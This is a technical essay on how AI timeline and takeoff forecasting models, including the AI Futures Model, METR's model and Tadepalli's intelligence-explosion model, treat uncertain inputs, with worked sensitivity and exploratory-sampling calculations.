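If the parties accept the distribution an ensemble is drawn from, they can use the ensemble to estimate probabilities and average costs directly, although the estimates still depend on the model. The ensemble is a poor basis for claims about unlikely regions because few runs fall there. With 200 runs and symmetric triangular distributions, probably no run will have two particular inputs both in the top tenth of their ranges, so the absence of failures there is almost no evidence that the plan is safe under those conditions.

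If the parties hold different beliefs, the analyst can report which beliefs favor which plan. For example, the density a·x^(a−1) is uniform at a = 1 and equals 2x at a = 2. Plan B has the lower average cost when a is above 1.43, so the parties only need to decide whether a is above or below that value.

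## How AI timeline and takeoff models treat uncertain inputs

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach stated capabilities, and takeoff models estimate how fast AI will improve once it contributes heavily to its own research. Specialists lack good measurements of some inputs, such as how much AI already speeds up research, and they disagree about the equations, so the problem meets RAND's definition of deep uncertainty. Most modelers in this field still choose a probability distribution for each input, draw many random combinations, and report the median date and the spread around it.

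### Models built on training compute

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of research tasks. This adds to research effort, which makes software and chips more efficient and raises effective compute further. The user sets the effective compute required for full automation and the gap between that and the amount required to automate 20% of the tasks. A smaller gap makes takeoff faster.

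With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task, would arrive in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and updating the model to reflect this moved its median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI released in 2025, sets the training requirement in a similar way. It also models the wider economy, so the gains from automation feed back into AI progress. With median settings, it projects AGI in 2034.

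### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model has 33 inputs by the count in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organization that measures AI capabilities. It divides progress into three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
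2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human help until it nears the limits of intelligence. Milestones include Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

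Each forecaster at the project chooses distributions for the inputs and correlations between some of them. The model then simulates many futures and produces distributions for the date of each milestone and the time between milestones. Visitors to the model's website can change the settings.

The median date can hide qualitatively different behavior across simulations. If AI research were fully automated and only research taste kept improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case under the December settings. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling would be faster than the last. A scenario discovery analysis could look for the inputs that determine which side of this regime boundary a run falls on.

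The forecasts have changed several times since. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original model predicted when this milestone would arrive from METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called that method serviceable but very weak, because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

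The AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coders and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model uses them to combine the results. The three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This agreement is weak evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have favored values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

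Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so deliberate slowdown is fixed at zero instead of being treated as an uncertain input.

### A version with eight inputs

METR's own model is much smaller and easier to explore. Its two equations are

dS/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + exp[−v(ln(CS) − ln E)]).

S is software efficiency, C is computing power and L is the number of human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, which reaches 50% when effective compute, CS, equals E. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their effort on each is L/(1 − f), which is twice L when f is 50% and 100 times L when f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and computing power, β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and v sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

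METR calls its input values "basically educated guesses". It puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, β between 0.3 and 1, and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold gain in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 67-fold gain if it is 4.2. METR draws the inputs from independent triangular distributions and gets a median date in 2032 for 99% automation.

The note includes its code, ranges and a sensitivity analysis, so an outsider can repeat the work. The sensitivity analysis fixes one input at a time and draws the others from their distributions. The median date reached 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6, and it was still 2034 with β at 0.9. METR infers that dates after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

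This condition requires both inputs to be high, and triangular sampling places few runs there. If the triangles are symmetric, about 0.4% of runs have 1/v above 3.6 and β above 0.9, compared with 3.2% under even sampling. At the 0.4% rate, there is an 85% chance that none of the 40 simulated futures in METR's graphs has both inputs that high.

### When the date itself is random

All these models are deterministic once the inputs are fixed. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask how uncertain the date of an intelligence explosion would be even if every input were known. They start from the power law used earlier for bisection, dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), in which capability A reaches infinity in finite time when ε is positive. They then replace smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε, and each idea multiplies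 A by 1 + h.

If w is the average wait for the first idea and q = (1 + h)^(−ε), the time to infinity has

mean w/(1 − q) and standard deviation w/√(1 − q²).

The researchers illustrate their results with ε = 0.39 and an initial pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Their formulas then give the following times, in months:

| Gain from each idea | Mean time to infinity | Standard deviation |
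|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 16.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 7.0 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 16.4 |

The more progress depends on a few large ideas, the more uncertain the date of an explosion becomes. Randomness doesn't change whether an explosion happens, which depends only on whether ε is positive. But in these models, any fixed delay between having an idea and benefiting from it, however short, prevents A from ever reaching infinity. The numbers are presented as illustrations, not forecasts.

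They show that if ε is uncertain and could be arbitrarily close to zero, the mean waiting time is infinite, even among runs that do explode. The average explosion date from such an ensemble would not converge as runs were added, so the analyst should report the median instead.

### Exploratory studies of AI

The closest published work to an exploratory ensemble on this subject concerns the economic effects of AI rather than its arrival date. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied Robust Decision Making to 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation, across thousands of futures. The model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. The uncertain inputs included the rate of automation, the productivity gain and how strongly tasks depend on one another.

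All the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether to also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own. Many packages achieved moderate growth, but the most ambitious growth targets required increasingly specific combinations of technology and policy.

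Sytsma measures robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios. Like the Inland Empire failure rate, this is a share of simulated futures, not a real-world probability. The finding that one kind of incentive appears in every leading package is therefore easier to rely on than the robustness scores themselves.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that influential timeline models lack independent validation. It recommends that outsiders challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate modeling. It also recommends that planners use forecasts to build scenarios, since defense planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum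 have similarly proposed exploratory modeling for AI governance.

### When the assumed curve determines the date

Critics of the timelines model behind *AI 2027* argued that its results came largely from the assumed shape of its growth curve. In one version, time horizons grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. The doublings then take 6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 60 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years wherever it started. The table shows the months needed to reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about one working month:

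| Starting time horizon | Constant six-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 | 32 |
| One second | 115 | 52 |

Starting from one second instead of one hour means AI is 3,600 times less capable by this measure. That delays the milestone by almost six years on the exponential curve, but by only 20 months on the superexponential one. Current ability, which is what people can measure, has much less influence on the result.

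The forecasters reply that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The time horizon must then become infinite at some point, which an exponential curve never does. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would be less dramatic than it sounds, because it would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test. AI could still lack other skills, such as creativity or continual learning. The reply therefore supports a curve that eventually bends upward, but it doesn't show whether the bend has begun or how sharp it will be.

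More sampling can address much of this objection, because analysts can vary the speedup from one doubling to the next. It is an adjustable input in the AI Futures Model, and METR found that changing it could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's December settings, switching to exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. Analysts should report the dates separately for exponential and superexponential growth, because a single median over both mostly reflects how much weight the forecaster gave to each.

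### Inputs without good data

Another objection is that a large ensemble of guesses is still made of guesses. The August update includes a simple model that shows how much the guesses matter. Coding uplift, u, is the factor by which AI speeds up coders, and the model assumes that u − 1 doubles at a constant rate. If each doubling takes d months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait in months is

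d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gap from 1 to 19 is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. He treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lower bound, based on a METR study. Anthropic employees reported a geometric mean of 4 in an internal survey, and the company's surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Combining these values gives:

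| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The required uplift matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds under four months.

These runs show which missing data would help most. A better measurement of today's uplift could move the date by years, so it would be more useful than further debate about the exact uplift an Automated Coder needs. But today's uplift is hard to measure. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep using the latest AI, their answers implied that it made their work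 only about 1.3 times as fast.

### After a surprising measurement

In November, the forecasters could compare their distributions with a new estimate from METR, which judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

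They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, which had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the dates later. These results and several simpler extrapolations led all the forecasters to expect the milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Filtering is a severe form of reweighting, with every weight equal to zero or one. If fewer than 4% of 10,000 runs qualify, fewer than 400 remain, and they come from the edge of the distributions that the forecasters chose. A more evenly spread design might have put more runs there. The 1.7 is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would reduce the part of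 the speedup due to AI.

But no filter can show that the equations are right. With unusual input values, a wrong model can match a single number and still make wrong predictions later. Lifland and colleagues considered both different input values and changes to the model as explanations for the miss, but reached no strong conclusion.

### Growth laws outside the usual family

Under the power law dA/dt = kAʳ, which takeoff models often assume, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this isn't true of fast growth in general. His main counterexample is

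dA/dt = A ln A.

The growth law's solution is A₀ raised to the power eᵗ, where A₀ is the starting level, assumed to be above 1. This solution eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Ord thinks the law could arise if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn from one another.

Suppose this law is true and an analyst fits a power law to it when A is 1,000. Matching both the current growth and how it is changing gives r = 1 + 1/ln(1,000), or about 1.14. The fitted curve goes to infinity exactly one unit of time later, when the true curve is at about 140 million. If the analyst refits the power law at that point, the new curve also goes to infinity one unit of time later.

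Sampling more values of k and r would not uncover the mistake, because every run uses the wrong equation. The two laws also give similar values near the point where the analyst fits them, so the analyst may not notice the mistake in the data either.

Ord concedes that with smooth equations like these, the range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time is narrow, and diminishing returns could easily push growth out of it. The range is much wider when progress comes in rounds, where an AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

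Suppose capability doubles each round, and the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years. But if no round can take less than three months, the first four rounds last 3.75 years, and after that capability grows exponentially, 16-fold a year. An analyst can vary the minimum round length like any other input, but only after adding it to the equations.

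### Alternative equations

The AI Futures Model shows how much a model's equations can affect its forecast. With median settings, it put a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, about five years later than the superexponential version of the *AI 2027* model had. The forecasters attributed about one year of that difference to new estimates of the input values, another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the other three to changes in how the model handled automation and experiments, including a bug fix. In August 2026 they changed the structure again so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which made takeoff somewhat slower.

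Some structural choices seem to matter less. METR left time horizons, research taste and the possibility of full automation out of its model and still got a date in the early 2030s. After trying other variations, it concluded that any reasonable timelines model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

Tadepalli objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as another milestone of AI research. People who expect long timelines often think this step depends on something else, such as collecting data in fields outside AI research. If they are right, faster AI research would shorten this step less than the model implies, and no setting of the model's existing inputs would represent their view.

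The forecasters adjust the results by hand to account for some of these doubts. In August, Halstead gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the time from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, to allow for steps the model might leave out. He also capped that time at two, five or ten years in some simulations, because the model doesn't include the automation of hardware research.

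An analyst could instead make these adjustments inputs by adding one switch for the growth law, one for a minimum generation time and one for a data bottleneck after AI research is automated. Running the same 1,000 input combinations under all eight versions of the model would take 8,000 runs, which is not many for a model as small as METR's. If the predicted dates differ more between versions than within them, better estimates of the other inputs won't settle the disagreement.

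## Exploring a simple takeoff model step by step

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a takeoff model small enough to explore with a calculator. The model uses six inputs to calculate whether AI progress could set off a software intelligence explosion, which the paper defines as an acceleration in AI progress that sustains itself without growth in computing power or human research staff.

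The model divides AI research into tasks, some of which AI can do. Progress in AI then helps research because more capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work on those tasks with the same computing power.

An explosion needs both. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the work AI can supply (measured in human researchers), α the share of tasks AI can do, and σ how easily work on one task makes up for missing work on another. Research output R then has two ceilings:

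R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.61. If AI supplies only as much work as the human staff, output can at most double, however capable the AI is. If AI work is unlimited, output can rise at most about 370-fold, because people still have to do the other 10% of the tasks. If σ is zero, that limit falls to tenfold.

### From the equations to a rule

Technology A improves according to

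dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β),

where δ sets the pace, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Tadepalli proves that an explosion occurs exactly when λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Nobody can measure these exponents separately, because A has no natural unit. But if research input and technology both grew steadily over some past period, at rates g_R and g_A, the equation implies that βg_A = λg_R. Efficiency grew at the rate g_ν = ηg_A, so λη/β equals g_ν/g_R, which is a ratio of two measurable growth rates. The same step works for capability, and the rule becomes

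r_E = g_ν/g_R > 1

r_C = k·s·g_h/[(1 − σ)g_R] > 1.

The product k·s·g_h is the rate at which software progress shrinks the share of the work that only humans can do. Here g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, and s is the fraction of that growth due to better software rather than larger training runs. Tadepalli assumes that the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), so a higher k means that long tasks make up less of the research work. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

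| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth in efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Log-normal |
| g_R | Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform |
| g_h | Growth in the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Log-normal |
| s | Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform |
| k | How fast work thins out in longer tasks | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform |
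| σ | Ease of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Uniform |

The three growth rates are in log points per year, so a rate of 0.92 multiplies efficiency by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. The ranges for g_ν and g_h are 95% intervals, so a few of Tadepalli's draws fall outside them. The other four ranges are hard limits.

Some of the inputs rest on little evidence. The baseline for k comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task over one hour lowers it from 1.31 to 0.52. No direct estimate of σ exists, so Tadepalli took its baseline from GATE and its range from GATE and a study of computing power and research labor.

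### What 200,000 random draws gave

At the baseline values, r_E is 1.07 and r_C is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. Efficiency is therefore right at the boundary, and capability is well past it.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations from the distributions in the table. Both ratios exceeded one in 49% of draws, only the capability ratio did in 37%, only the efficiency ratio did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, a result he considers more robust than the 49%.

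He warns that the 49% "is not the probability" of an explosion. He chose the distributions to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy and too tied to past AI development to support a precise probability.

To see which input matters most, he calculated first-order Sobol' indices. Let Y be 1 if a draw explodes and 0 if it doesn't. The index of input xᵢ is

Sᵢ = 1 − E[Var(Y | xᵢ)]/Var(Y),

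the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if someone learned xᵢ exactly. It is 0.45 for g_ν, 0.11 for g_R and no more than 0.02 for any of the others. Learning all five of the other inputs together would remove only 24%. Better data on efficiency would therefore do more than anything else to settle whether the model predicts an explosion.

An input with a low index can still affect the output, though. The 45% and the 24% add up to 69%, so the remaining 31% comes from g_ν interacting with other inputs.

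### Eight runs by hand

The calculations from here on are not in Tadepalli's paper. They use his rule and ranges, but explore the input space instead of sampling from his distributions.

Varying one input at a time from the baseline gives a misleading picture of capability. Lowering k to 0.52 reduces r_C from 3.45 to 1.37, and lowering σ to zero reduces it to 1.35. No other single change brings it that low, so capability never appears to rule out an explosion. But lowering both k and σ reduces r_C to 0.53, which makes an explosion impossible.

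An eight-run Latin hypercube with midpoint placement varies all six inputs together. Numbering the slices from 1 to 8, the orders for runs 1 to 8 are:

- g_ν: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8
- g_R: 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 8, 3, 6
- k: 3, 6, 1, 8, 5, 2, 7, 4
- s: 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3
- g_h: 2, 7, 5, 1, 8, 4, 6, 3
- σ: 4, 8, 2, 6, 3, 7, 1, 5

In run 3, for example, g_ν is in slice 3, so its coordinate is (3 − 0.5)/8 = 0.3125 and its value is 0.42 + 1.60 × 0.3125 = 0.92. The ratios below come from unrounded inputs.

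| Run | g_ν | g_R | k | s | g_h | σ | r_E | r_C | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 1.72 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.60 | No |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 0.34 | 2.21 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 6.57 | No |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 2.01 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.66 | No |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.57 | 1.30 | 4.95 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 2.31 | 0.26 | 1.96 | 2.29 | Yes |
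| 6 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.92 | 0.67 | 1.36 | 2.18 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.72 | 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 2.11 | 0.05 | 2.15 | 3.09 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.92 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 1.82 | 0.47 | 1.94 | 1.66 | Yes |

Five of the eight runs explode, and the other three have the slowest efficiency growth. Run 3 also shows the capability failure that changing one parameter at a time missed, because k and σ are both low in that run.

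Whether a run explodes depends on more than g_ν, even though the runs in this table are consistent with a simple threshold in g_ν somewhere between 0.92 and 1.12. Run 2 misses by only 2%, and a slightly lower g_R would have made it explode. No run combines fast efficiency growth with insufficient capability, although such combinations exist. The design also has a correlation of −0.71 between g_R and k, so it can't separate their effects. It is fine for checking the arithmetic, but a real study would use thousands of runs, which take well under a second with this model.

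### The same ranges on different scales

The share of the input space where r_E exceeds one follows from the input ranges, so no runs are needed to calculate it. With even scales, 54% of the g_ν range lies above 1.15, the highest value of g_R, so r_E exceeds one there whatever g_R is. Another 32% lies between 0.64 and 1.15, the range of g_R, and r_E exceeds one in half of that part. In total, r_E exceeds one in 70% of the input space.

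Other scales give very different answers. For example, the design could instead spread its points evenly over doubling time, which is ln 2 divided by the growth rate.

| How g_ν and g_R are spread | g_ν above 1.15 | r_E above one |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, as growth rates | 54% | 70% |
| Evenly, on a log scale | 36% | 55% |
| Evenly, as doubling times | 20% | 38% |
| Tadepalli's distributions | 29% | 56% |

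The logarithmic result is close to Tadepalli's 56% because both are centered on a g_ν of about 0.92, while the evenly spread range is centered on 1.22. Growth rates and doubling times contain the same information, but sufficient efficiency looks likely with one and unlikely with the other. With a baseline this close to the boundary, the share of exploding runs depends mostly on how the analyst spread g_ν.

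Adding the capability condition requires averaging over all six inputs. A numerical calculation gives these shares:

| Ratios above one | Tadepalli's draws | Evenly spread growth rates and other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both (explosion) | 49% | 64% |
| Only capability | 37% | 26% |
| Only efficiency | 7% | 7% |
| Neither | 7% | 3% |

### Boxes that hold under any weighting

The shares depend on the scale, but some regions give the same outcome throughout. If g_ν is below 0.64, it is below every g_R in the range, so r_E is below one and no explosion can occur.

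At the other end, when g_ν is at least 1.15, k is at least 1.2 and σ is at least 0.5, the least favorable values of the other inputs give r_C = 1.2 × 0.31 × 1.57/(0.5 × 1.15) = 1.02. Since r_E also exceeds one (except at the corner where g_ν and g_R both equal 1.15), every run in this box explodes.

The table gives the density and coverage of each box, counting explosions as the runs of interest. All figures use even scales.

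| Box | Share of input space | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν below 0.64 | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| g_ν at least 1.15 | 54% | 90% | 77% |
| g_ν at least 1.15, k at least 1.2, σ at least 0.5 | 11% | 100% | 17% |

The middle box is the most useful summary. Its one condition captures about three quarters of the explosions. If we count all runs with r_E above one, whether or not capability is sufficient, the same box has a density of 100% and a coverage of 77%. The runs inside the box that don't explode all lack sufficient capability, and k and σ matter for these runs despite their tiny Sobol' indices.

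The densities of 0% and 100% hold for any distribution inside the ranges, so two people with different beliefs can both accept them. This is the exploration's main addition to Tadepalli's analysis. The exploration also explains two of his results. When his draws are ranked by efficiency growth, explosions occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. The slowest fifth is below about 0.66, so nearly all of it is in the box where explosions are impossible. The fastest fifth is above about 1.29, where efficiency is always sufficient and only a lack of capability can prevent an explosion. Capability was sufficient in 85% of all his draws.

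The boxes also matter for policy. Tadepalli suggests that a government could prevent an explosion by capping efficiency progress, and calculates that this would require lowering efficiency returns by about 6% at the baseline. Preventing one across the full range of g_R would require cutting efficiency growth by 30%, from 0.92 to 0.64.

When g_ν is between 0.64 and 1.15, no threshold on g_ν alone can separate the runs, because the boundary is the slanted line g_ν = g_R. Adding the ratio g_ν/g_R to the results as an extra column allows a single threshold to separate them.

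### Testing the ranges against newer data

The range for g_h comes from a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That gives

g_h = ln 2/(3.6/12) = 2.31,

near the top of the range of 1.57 to 2.36. A doubling time below about 3.5 months would be outside it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a 10% shorter doubling time would already put g_h at 2.57, so an analyst repeating the exercise should raise the upper limit.

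Setting g_h to 2.31 would change little. At the baseline, it raises r_C from 3.45 to about 4.1 and leaves r_E unchanged. Even if capability were always sufficient, the share of explosions could rise only from 49% to 56% in Tadepalli's draws, and from 64% to 70% with even scales.

The longest task in Tadepalli's sample took people 18.5 hours, but METR now puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. His formula has to extrapolate beyond his sample, and his value of k may not hold there. If k is 0.52 for very long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

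Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the trend since 2023 includes some of that easier stretch, it may overstate how fast capability grows later.

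The range for g_ν matters most, and the estimates of it disagree badly. The first four rows are the estimates Tadepalli combined, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last row uses a figure from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which cites estimates that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months and adds that inference efficiency, the kind used in Tadepalli's model, may be growing even faster.

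| Basis of the estimate | g_ν | r_E if g_R is 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power for image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Gains that don't depend on the scale of training | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months | 1.85 | 2.15 |

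The estimate of 0.09 is far below the range, even though it helped set the baseline. If the range started at 0.09, the share of the input space with r_E above one would fall from 70% to 58% on even scales and from 55% to 28% on logarithmic ones.

Whether to extend the range depends on why that estimate is so low. It is low because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Many others help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so progress from them might not continue if computing power stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this makes an explosion less likely. He thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He also asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the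 question.

The lower limit of g_R, 0.64, also needs checking, because no study estimated it. Tadepalli chose it to mirror the upper limit around the baseline. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. At that rate, even the slowest efficiency growth in his range gives r_E = 0.42/0.21 = 2, and the box in which explosions never happen disappears. However, staff growth at the leading companies is arguably the better measure of effort at the frontier.

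Reports that AI progress has sped up, such as the METR estimate that Lifland and colleagues used, don't by themselves imply a higher r_E. Tadepalli uses staff growth for g_R because AI did only a small share of past research. If AI now does much more, total research effort is growing faster than staff. Doubling both g_ν and g_R would leave r_E at 1.07.

### Adding a limit on experiments

In Tadepalli's model, computing power is used only to run AI researchers. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments. He leaves this need out, though he calls it one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. He also leaves out full automation of research, and he treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency. More runs of the six-input model can't test the effect of any of these omissions.

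A seventh input can give a rough idea of how much experiments might matter. Suppose research output is proportional to (labor)^(1−w) × (experiments)^w, where w is the weight on experiments, and computing power for experiments has grown at 1.3 log points a year, a figure that Tadepalli cites. If that computing power then stops growing and efficiency gains don't make experiments cheaper, the efficiency ratio becomes

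r_E = (1 − w)g_ν/[(1 − w)g_R + 1.3w].

| Weight on experiments, w | r_E at baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| One third | 0.61 |
| Two thirds | 0.27 |

At the baseline, a weight of just over 4% is enough to prevent an explosion. With the fastest efficiency growth in the range, it takes 47%. Tadepalli mentions a spending-based weight of about two thirds when he sets the upper limit of g_R, but he uses it only to measure past growth in research inputs, not to limit future research.

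Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, which is a reason to doubt such limits. Including this effect in the formula raises r_E from 0.27 to 0.52 at a weight of two thirds, but doesn't change the break-even weight. More efficient experiments would have helped past research too, so the same historical progress would imply that the difficulty of finding ideas is increasing faster.

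The formula could still be too pessimistic, because nobody knows whether labor and experiments combine this way. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of computing power, which he thinks rules out the strictest limits. With a weight of two thirds, doubling the speed would have required eight times as much labor. He thinks computing power could still plausibly become a bottleneck later, and modeling that would require a weight that rises as labor becomes more abundant.
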